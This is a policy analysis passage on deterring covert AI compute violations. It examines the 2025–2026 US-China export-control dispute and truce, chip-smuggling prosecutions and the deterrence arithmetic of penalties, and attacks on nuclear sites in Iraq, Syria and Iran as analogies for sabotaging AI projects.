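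On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department closed a gap in its Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. Until then, a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The new Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The department added their stakes together, so two listed owners with 30 and 20 per cent were enough, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule targeted the kind of evasion through corporate structures that makes covert misuse of chips hard to attribute.

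China announced much broader rare-earth controls ten days later. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value, and officials would decide case by case whether to allow uses in advanced chips. President Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea.

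China's controls look like retaliation, and its commerce ministry complained at the time about the American rule. But officials probably needed more than ten days to draft such detailed controls, so China may have prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion. American officials called the controls an attempt to seize power over global supply chains. The dispute's outcome fits the spiral interpretation, or simply hard bargaining, better than a failure of deterrence. Both sides made concessions of comparable weight, and neither responded to the other's concession by immediately demanding more.

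Private information may have mattered too. The American government apparently underestimated how much disruption China was willing to cause, and discovered its mistake within three weeks. The dispute also harmed a third country. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, had a Chinese owner on the Entity List. The Dutch government intervened in the company on 30 September, for what it said were its own reasons, and China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers in Europe warned that they might have to stop production.

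### What the truce suspended

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, the changes that the Affiliates Rule had made to the export regulations. The rule had been in force for six weeks, and its licence requirements would return automatically unless the bureau extended the suspension. China's commerce ministry suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026.

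The White House also announced that China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. According to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), this would in effect remove some controls China had maintained since 2023. However, the exports would still be licensed, so China kept the legal means to restrict them again.

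Keeping both sets of restrictions ready helped to solve the commitment problem. Neither government had to trust the other's long-term intentions, because either could restore its own restrictions if the other broke the bargain. But this works only while both threats would still do damage, and each country is trying to weaken the other's. Trump has promoted agreements with allies to reduce their dependence on any single foreign supplier of minerals. In November 2026 The Straits Times quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that they could buy with a licence, while China developed its own. A government that expects its threat to weaken soon has a reason to carry it out before then.

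The truce also weakened enforcement. A listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary as long as no other control applied. Other would-be violators could see that Washington was willing to trade away a rule against evasion when the target had something Washington needed.

### The suspension comes due

Bessent announced on 24 September 2026, ahead of the deadline, that the two governments had agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). In November the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. The law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the bureau neither repealed nor changed the rule. The bureau gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through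 January 10, 2027* (2026), but it had suspended the rule in exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth controls. The agreement implies that China's suspension also continues, though it is unclear whether Beijing has published a notice saying so.

A week later the United States tightened chip controls in another way, with the new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies in third countries. In June, China's commerce ministry had only protested an earlier American move on chip "loopholes", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). This time it promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Reports from the Shenzhen summit that week mention no actual countermeasure. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that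 the rule took effect on the day the presidents met, that China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, and that Xi spoke of preventing escalation.

| Step | Punishment, bargaining or both? |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Mainly denial, because it closed a route for evasion; bargaining once Washington agreed to suspend it |
| China's rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Both: they answered American restrictions and gave China something to trade |
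| US threat of a 100 per cent tariff, October 2025 | Both: a penalty for the controls, with a deadline that left time to withdraw them |
| Truce, October 2025 | Bargaining |
| Extension to January 2027 | Bargaining |
| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | Mainly denial, with threats of punishment against data centres and host countries |
| China's warning, November 2026 | Bargaining, through a conditional threat of punishment |

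No step in the dispute punished a particular covert violation by the other state. The new rule followed allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China, but it applied to the whole trade. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how a government would react if another exposed and penalized its secret training run. It is better evidence that a large economy will answer chip restrictions with restrictions of its own, and that both governments will stop well short of a complete break when each can hurt the other.

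The restraint shown in November 2026 may not last. The truce was due to expire in less than two months, and China could then retaliate without breaking it. Trump had also postponed tougher chip limits because he did not want to insult China just before his visit, according to American reports cited by HeadTopics.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026, the governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents alongside the dialogue (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue under the same arrangement as their trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they had held the first session by the time of the agreement and would hold another before the end of November.

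Placing the dialogue under the trade talks involves officials who can make real offers, but it also exposes the dialogue to quarrels over tariffs and chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute over chip access might affect the next discussion.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the channel's purpose on 10 November, in a speech reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel would also let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did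 not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The Shenzhen summit produced broad statements about AI. Besides the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November, or any use of the channel.

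A working channel could still make escalation less likely in some cases. If an AI system made by one country attacked computers in the other, a prompt warning could keep the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. The channel would help less with covert training, because Bessent described it as a way for each side to report serious incidents with its own models, and a violator would not report itself. A government that suspected a hidden run would need the right to ask questions and see the site's records. The two countries have announced no such arrangement.

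## Punishing chip smugglers

Chip smuggling is the only kind of covert compute violation with a substantial record of punishment. The evidence comes from court cases, agency statistics and estimates of how many chips were successfully smuggled, so it tests the theory of deterrence more directly than models or Cold War analogies can. But the results may not apply to governments.

### The rules and the penalties

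Exporters need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to China, but the government has changed its policy on particular chips. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* explains that about eight months later President Trump decided to allow sales of the stronger H200, which now requires case-by-case approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and investigates violations, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

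BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Its head of export enforcement, David Peters, told Congress that this was "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). The bureau can also bar a company from exporting American goods, or make it much harder for the company to buy them.

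Criminal penalties are more severe. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a conspiracy to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracies to smuggle or defraud carry up to five years each. A judge may impose much less than these maximums.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. At the rate assumed earlier, that many chips working together could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days, although they are scattered among many buyers. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

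Epoch AI blended two calculations. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations report as missing or allegedly diverted by smugglers. The researchers discount this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scale it up to account for undetected smuggling.

The range is wide largely because nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling investigators and journalists notice. Nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving servers made by Super Micro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. In a rough version of the calculation, counting three quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the Megaspeed ones, the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions, leaves about 191,000 H100-equivalents. If 80 per cent of what the reports describe is accurate,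 153,000 remain. If those are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 610,000. If they are only a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they are 80 per cent, it is 190,000. Epoch AI based its guess at this share partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second calculation multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 the researchers assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from Epoch AI's full version of the first calculation. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both calculations rely heavily on press reports, sometimes about the same chips.

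An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data unreliable. Epoch AI modelled its second calculation on this work, so the two estimates aren't independent.

### Settlements, guilty pleas and charges

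In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for exporting chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems incurred a $95 million penalty for supplying chip-design technology to listed companies. These were the largest recent civil penalties, and neither involved AI chips. Both companies are established and can pay such sums. The main AI chip cases are criminal, and most are unfinished.

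| Case | What the defendants admit or prosecutors allege | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and its founder, Texas | Exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Both pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, a front company | Exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong | Conspiring to evade the controls with firms in Hong Kong and China | Charged, December 2025 |
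| Super Micro servers | Diverting servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one is a fugitive |
| Greg Lui, California | Smuggling more than $300 million of servers | Arrested and indicted, October 2026 |
| Taiwanese server case | Smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million | Several people charged, August 2026 |

The convictions of Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, were part of a wider investigation in which the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Yuan and Gong were arrested in the same operation. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a network that put a fake brand name on Nvidia chips and declared them as generic computer parts. The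 Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) also alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries in the case against Lui.

The Super Micro case is by far the largest. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China. They allege that at least $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection after the real ones had gone to China, and someone used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

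Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other two defendants. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies them, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. According to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, the court will not sentence Sun until September 2027, almost four years after the alleged scheme began. Someone who discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would give that sentence about 69 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

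Authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than two years when the US government put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to it 17 months earlier. Blacklisting can stop future purchases, but it does not recover chips already shipped.

### The smuggler's sum

Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million of chips and expects a profit of $3 million, which he loses if caught. The maximum fine is twice the transaction, or $20 million. By the basic condition derived earlier, the threat deters him if his chance of being fined exceeds 3/(3 + 20), or 13 per cent. At the February hearing Peters suggested that penalties could start at four times the transaction, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. A fine of $40 million would deter him if the chance exceeded 7 per cent.

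The profit margin matters as much as the fine for deterrence. Epoch AI notes that chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent. In another, $50 million of chips sold for $103 million. Several intermediaries, each with their own costs, may share the mark-up, so a single smuggler may not earn all of it.

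| Profit as a share of the transaction | Chance of a fine needed at twice the transaction | At four times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 33% | 20% |

Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent measures the share of smuggled chips that somebody eventually notices, including those that only journalists have traced, not one smuggler's chance of paying a fine. A 25 per cent chance of a fine would seem high enough to deter a smuggler with a 30 per cent margin. If half of all detections led to a fine, the chance would be 12.5 per cent. That would be slightly too low to deter the smuggler at the current maximum fine, but high enough if the maximum were four times the value of the transaction.

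Smugglers risk more with each deal, because an investigation of one shipment can uncover the earlier ones. Suppose each deal carries a 5 per cent chance of exposing everything so far. On the third deal, the expected profit is 28.5 per cent of a transaction's value, after allowing for the chance of losing it. But the smuggler also risks fines on all three deals totalling six times the value of one transaction, so the expected fine is 30 per cent of that value and he would do better to stop after two deals. The Super Micro scheme allegedly grew over time, which suggests that the people behind it saw the danger as small or did not expect to pay such a fine.

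They may well have been right not to expect it. A shell company with assets worth a tenth of the transaction can't pay a fine of twice the transaction's value, let alone four times. If the most it can lose is those assets and a 30 per cent profit, only a chance of punishment above 75 per cent will deter it. Raising the maximum fine therefore affects companies like Applied Materials much more than front companies.

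### What prison adds

Prison can deter a smuggler who has no assets or has hidden them. It also punishes the person who made the decision, whereas shareholders may end up paying a company's fine. An employee who earns only a small commission on a large diversion has especially little reason to risk years in prison.

The threat of prison deters less as profits grow, because the maximum sentence does not rise with the value of the chips. Suppose a broker would give up $10 million to avoid the sentence he expects. A 9 per cent chance of prison would make him refuse a deal worth $1 million to him. For a deal worth $30 million, the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent. Deterring large schemes therefore requires both prison and the confiscation of profits.

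A prison sentence also requires an arrest. Ruei-Tsang Chang, the third defendant in the Super Micro case, worked in Taiwan and remains a fugitive. Sellers inside China are out of reach, and selling the chips there is not a crime. Other governments can punish some smugglers whom US authorities cannot arrest. Taiwan plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to its controlled exports, so smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

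Almost all of the deterrence in the Taiwanese plan would come from prison. A $40 million shipment with a 30 per cent margin makes a profit of $12 million, so the fine alone would deter only a smuggler who was more than 99 per cent sure of being caught.

### Has punishment reduced smuggling?

American penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. Indictments and arrests rose much less, from 112 to 162, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Both sets of figures cover all controlled goods, not just chips. The Cadence penalty made up most of the $108 million in administrative penalties. A smuggler following the news would have learned more about how severe penalties could be than how likely they were, although research on ordinary crime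 suggests that likelihood matters more.

Smuggling rose in the same period. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. Part of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips, since the number of chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. The April 2025 ban on the H20 also gave Chinese buyers a new reason to use the black market. At least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after controls tightened, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025).

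This increase does not show that punishment failed, because most of the criminal cases in the table became public in November 2025 or later, and Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025. Epoch AI thinks prosecutions in 2026 may have discouraged smugglers, but the available figures stop too early to tell.

Black-market prices could help show why sales had fallen if someone tracked them alongside volumes. Prices should rise as sales fall if punishment drove smugglers out of business, but fall with sales if buyers lost interest. The known mark-ups come from separate deals in different chips, so they don't show a trend.

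Trade records give better evidence of the routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found three likely pathways for restricted chips: direct purchases by research institutions, shipments through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and purchases through layers of shell companies (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the controls tightened. Traders evidently respond to new rules, but most of this activity came before the recent prosecutions,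 so it can't show whether those prosecutions pushed smugglers onto new routes.

Demand inside China has not disappeared. In November 2025, Maruccia suggested in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that smuggling had effectively ended because Beijing had told technology companies to use domestic chips. But Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips a year later, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Some of those chips may have entered the country long before.

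Even if smuggling clearly fell in 2026, it would be hard to credit punishment, because Chinese companies had other ways to get compute. American officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though these may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Companies could also rent chips in Southeast Asia until the November rule restricted this. Nvidia argues that progress at the Chinese chip-maker Huawei has removed the need to smuggle, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but better domestic chips would reduce demand for smuggled ones.

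Licensed sales also make smuggling less profitable and so easier to deter. If a legal supply of H200s cut a smuggler's margin from 30 to 10 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of a fine would be enough to deter him, down from 13 per cent. But the government would then be reducing smuggling partly by letting China have the chips, which defeats much of the purpose of the rule. Licensing may also weaken the threat of punishment, because a smuggler might conclude that his crime could soon be legal. The Justice Department announced the charges against Yuan and Gong, in an operation that had targeted H200 smuggling, on the same day that Trump signalled he would allow H200 sales.

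### Raising the chance of being caught

BIS has few people to look for smuggled chips. At the February hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it had only 11 export control officers checking goods overseas. The bureau completed 1,840 checks worldwide in the 2025 fiscal year, about 88 per cent of them by its overseas officers. That is nearly 150 checks for each of the 11 officers, across all controlled goods, not just chips. Staff turnover and a long government shutdown also slowed the bureau's licensing and public engagement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

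The administration has asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that the plan includes 40 more officers abroad. Peters also wants to extend the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten. This would help investigators who uncover a scheme late, but it would not help recover the chips.

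More visits won't help much if smugglers can fool the inspectors. According to GZERO Media, Nvidia and Super Micro often leave customer checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep selling. Some warning signs are visible without a visit. American officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai buyer in the Super Micro case lacked the data-centre capacity for the servers it ordered. Nvidia replies that a start-up's growth plans are not a red flag, and that servers can help a young company raise money for a building.

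Chips that report their location would make dummy servers much less useful. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which identifies chips and their locations for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count cited earlier.

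Congress may make such measures compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more powerful chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither act was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

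The details will determine how much the act adds to deterrence. The version that a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections, and gave it up to a year to impose the first requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that an operator could move evidence before a predictable visit. This objection is sound for scheduled inspections but weaker for continuous location checks. Even continuous checks would show only where a chip is, so investigators would still need sales records to find out who sent it there.

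### Heavier fines and self-reporting

Companies sometimes discover their own violations and report them to BIS, which might never have found them otherwise. Peters warned that much heavier fines could discourage this. Suppose a company finds that it sold $10 million of chips without a licence and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that BIS will discover the sale. At the current maximum fine of $20 million, keeping quiet costs it $5 million on average. Confessing saves it money only if BIS cuts the fine by more than 75 per cent.

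Doubling the maximum doesn't change that percentage, but it doubles the difference in cost between confessing and staying silent. With a 50 per cent discount, confessing costs $10 million under the current maximum, $5 million more than staying silent. If the maximum were $40 million, confessing would cost $10 million more than staying silent. With a 90 per cent discount, confessing is $3 million cheaper than staying silent under the current maximum and would be $6 million cheaper under the higher one. Heavier fines therefore discourage self-reporting only if the discount is too small or the company can't count on getting it.

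BIS has been lenient with less serious violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* describes an earlier policy under which BIS settled some pending cases without a fine if the company improved its training and compliance. In the most serious self-reported cases, however, the Justice Department assigns its own attorney. An executive who fears prison may then keep quiet even if confessing would save the company money.

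A pending House bill, H.R. 5853, would raise civil penalties for export violations. Congress.wiki's summary, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, warns of higher compliance costs for small businesses and possible retroactive liability. Higher penalties for past conduct might discourage companies from reporting violations they had been about to disclose. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that the government has scaled back training and outreach as fines have risen. Companies that do not understand the rules are more likely to break them by accident, and larger fines do little to prevent accidental violations.

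## Evidence from attacks on nuclear sites and data centres

No government is known to have attacked a data centre to stop a forbidden training run. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear sites, and consists of a few case histories, some intelligence estimates and one data set.

An attack can delay a secret programme and influence whether the target continues openly, hides its work or gives up. Other governments may also draw lessons from it. People who disagree about whether an attack "worked" often have different effects in mind.

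There are few cases to learn from. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes three attacks as arguably the only ones aimed specifically at a nuclear programme: the sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43 and Israel's air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Several other nuclear sites came under attack in wider wars.

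### Iraq's Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel believed the reactor served a secret weapons programme and wanted to strike before it started operating, because bombing a working reactor could have caused a meltdown. The raid achieved that aim, although Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that it may not have made Israel safer in the longer term.

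Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme. In an article that Media Matters quotes, she wrote that before the raid Iraq had no organisation, staff or money set aside for acquiring nuclear weapons. Three months afterwards it set up a secret programme with all three and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein, and a decade later it was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

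The reactor was less dangerous than Israel feared. According to the Belfer Center brief, Iraq meant to use it to gain experience for a later reactor better suited to producing plutonium. International inspectors monitored the reactor, and France had promised to shut it down if it detected any misuse, as USC Dornsife notes. The raid therefore replaced a monitored site with a programme that outsiders could not watch.

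According to figures from the political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The earlier figures presumably include ordinary nuclear research, since Braut-Hegghammer found no dedicated weapons staff. Part of the increase also reflects the harder route of enriching uranium, which takes a large industrial plant. The higher cost is therefore evidence of the obstacle the raid created as well as of Saddam's determination.

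Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, argued in 2012 that Iraq and Syria never fully resumed their programmes. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disagrees about Iraq, pointing out that UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how close Iraq had come to producing a bomb.

A better defence of the raid is that it delayed an Iraqi bomb until something else stopped Iraq. To use invented numbers, suppose that without the raid there was a 30 per cent chance that Iraq would pursue a bomb, and that it would have needed eight years to build one. Suppose the raid raised the chance to 90 per cent but lengthened the time to 12 years. Iraq has no bomb for the first eight years either way. Between the eighth and twelfth years, the raid reduces the chance of an Iraqi bomb from 30 per cent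 to zero. After that, the raid triples the chance to 90 per cent. A war that ended the programme in the tenth year would make the raid look like a success. Whether a raid is worthwhile therefore depends on how long the attacker needs the delay to last. A government that wanted only a few months to negotiate limits on AI might accept a more determined rival in exchange for that time.

### Syria's reactor

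On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Syria didn't retaliate, and nobody has shown that it tried to build another reactor. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, which probably made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to do nothing, as Carson's theory of secrecy would predict. But Israel's silence also limited what other governments could learn from the attack at the time. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so the case is weak evidence of whether a more stable country would have tried to rebuild.

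Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that a country's response to an attack depends on how advanced its nuclear programme is, which could explain why Iraq and Syria behaved differently. A country at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find another foreign supplier. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel will recover faster, and the officials who built the programme will want to restore it. Results are likely to be mixed for countries between these stages. Syria seems to have relied heavily on North Korea, so it fits the early stage fairly well. Iraq was hardly more advanced in 1981 but responded with far more determination. Braut-Hegghammer allows for such exceptions because a country's other security fears also affect its decision about whether to rebuild.

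### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested what made an attack more likely. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack if they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways, and they would accept serious consequences to stop a programme they saw as a serious threat.

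This gives some support to the prediction behind MAIM, that a frightened state would sabotage a rival's AI project despite the risks. The support is limited because the data set also includes attacks that leaders considered but decided against, such as a US attack on China's nuclear programme during the Cold War. The data are therefore better evidence of what makes leaders consider an attack than of what makes them carry one out. They also end before the attacks on Syria and Iran.

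The findings also make the effects of an attack harder to measure. If states attack the programmes they fear most, their targets may be unusually determined from the start. Comparing those targets with countries that nobody attacked would then make force look less effective than it is. Attackers also tend to choose sites they can destroy, which biases the comparison the other way. Both biases are difficult to correct with so few cases.

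### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that had not formally ended by late November. The 2026 campaign focused on conventional military targets but also damaged nuclear sites, including entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant.

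Evidence on the delay comes mainly from American intelligence estimates, which three sources described to Reuters. The Reuters report, from May 2026, appears in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives the best account of what inspectors can still see.

| | Before June 2025 | Since then |
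|---|---|---|
| Time Iran would need to build a bomb | 3–6 months | 9–12 months |
| Enrichment plants known to be operating | Three | None; attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three |
| Inspections | Almost daily | None, except at the Bushehr power plant |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg, nearly all of it verified | Location and condition unconfirmed |

The attacks appear to have set Iran back by three to nine months, or about six comparing the middle of each range. All of that delay came from the 2025 strikes, since the estimate did not change after two more months of war. The figures apply only if Iran decides to build a bomb, which it denies wanting to do.

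The delay may be longer than the estimates suggest. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of leading scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, has argued that Iran is also less able to defend its nuclear sites, which would make a rush to build a bomb easier to interrupt. But the former intelligence analyst Eric Brewer said that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The IAEA estimates that the 60 per cent enriched uranium would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. President Trump ignored this stockpile when he claimed in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

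The attacks gave other governments extra months but also left them with less information about Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September, then cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution criticising Iran. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

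A strike that delays a bomb can still leave other governments less time to respond if it also ends inspections, because they may discover the attempt much later. If Iran had rushed to build a bomb in early 2025 and inspectors had noticed almost at once, governments would have had three to six months to respond. If intelligence agencies without inspectors took eight months to notice the same attempt today, governments would have only one to four months, even though Iran would need about twice as long to finish. Nobody knows how long detection would really take, and intelligence agencies might notice much sooner.

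The attacks even prevented the inspection of one suspicious site. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Nearly a year and a half later, the IAEA had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was.

It is unclear what Iran has decided to do. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This is some evidence that Iran is not reacting as Iraq did, but a government that wanted to hide its work would probably choose new sites. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq rebuilt out of sight, and satellite images do not show what is inside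 tunnels.

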